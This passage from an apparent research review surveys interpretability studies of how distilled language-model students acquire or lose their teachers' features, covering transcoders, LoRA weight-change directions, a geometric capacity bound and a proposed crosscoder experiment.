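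*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* used a different method to study the same kind of distillation, modelling the changes in every MLP of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Only about 9% of the features concerned reasoning behaviour, and the rest concerned general language or technical content. About 2.5% of the features controlled hesitation words, and removing these features more than halved the length of answers without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The method identifies changes in computation but does not show whether the underlying representations were new.

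*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train small Qwen, Llama and OLMo students on answers from larger Qwen and Llama models, including some from a different family than the student. It then looked for directions that each student's weight changes had in common across several versions of the teacher. Removing these directions cut hesitation words such as "wait" to between 0.2% and 10% of their former frequency. In many cases, though, removing random directions of similar strength from the weight changes worked nearly as well. The study compares changes within each student, so it doesn't show whether student and teacher represent hesitation alike.

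*OPMD* (2026) would be an interesting addition because it passes on more than the teacher's outputs. Learned maps first translate the teacher's internal states into a form that the student's later layers can use, and the student then trains to produce the translated states itself. If any on-policy method gives a student its teacher's features, *OPMD* seems a likely candidate.

No crosscoder study appears to have examined a pruned student or one distilled from scratch. These students would be a better test of whether distillation can create features. Every student discussed so far began as a capable language model, so it already had most of the features it needed. A student with random initial weights has to learn them all. An experiment with image classifiers gives some reason to expect it to learn specifically from its teacher. Ojha and colleagues trained a student to match the outputs of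 a colour-insensitive teacher, without showing it recoloured images during training. The student gave the same answer to original and recoloured images 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for an independently trained network.

A student may still learn only part of what its teacher represents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found in a small experiment that even students as wide as their teacher didn't learn all its neurons. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, predict how many features a narrower student must lose. They estimate that a layer of width $d$ can hold at most $d \cdot g$ features, where

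$$g = \frac{1}{p \ln(1/p)}$$

and $p$ is the probability that a feature is active on a token. An SAE trained on Pythia-410M had about 28,700 features in use, with $p$ close to 0.008, which gives about 27 features per dimension. A student of width 128 should then keep only about 3,400 of them.

The distilled students had five widths, from 128 to the teacher's 1024. The narrower students matched the teacher's predictions less well, as expected. But even the full-width student ended with 44% of the narrowest student's error, so limited width explained only part of the error. Simple classifiers could still detect French, legal text and four other broad categories from the narrowest student's activations almost as well as from the teacher's. If that student had lost 25,000 features, most of them must have represented much finer distinctions than these.

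The prediction depends heavily on the feature count, which may reflect the size of the SAE as much as the network. The SAE had room for only 32,768 features, and most were in use. A larger SAE might have found many more, which would raise the predicted loss. Sarkar and Deka also measured features only in the teacher, so they couldn't check which ones the students lacked.

A crosscoder could check this. The students use the teacher's vocabulary and also have 24 layers, so tokens line up and layers at the same depth are an obvious first pair to compare. If the theory is right, the number of features exclusive to the teacher should rise steadily as the student gets narrower, and the first features the student loses should be those that contribute least to the teacher's activations. Independently trained networks of the same widths would be a control.
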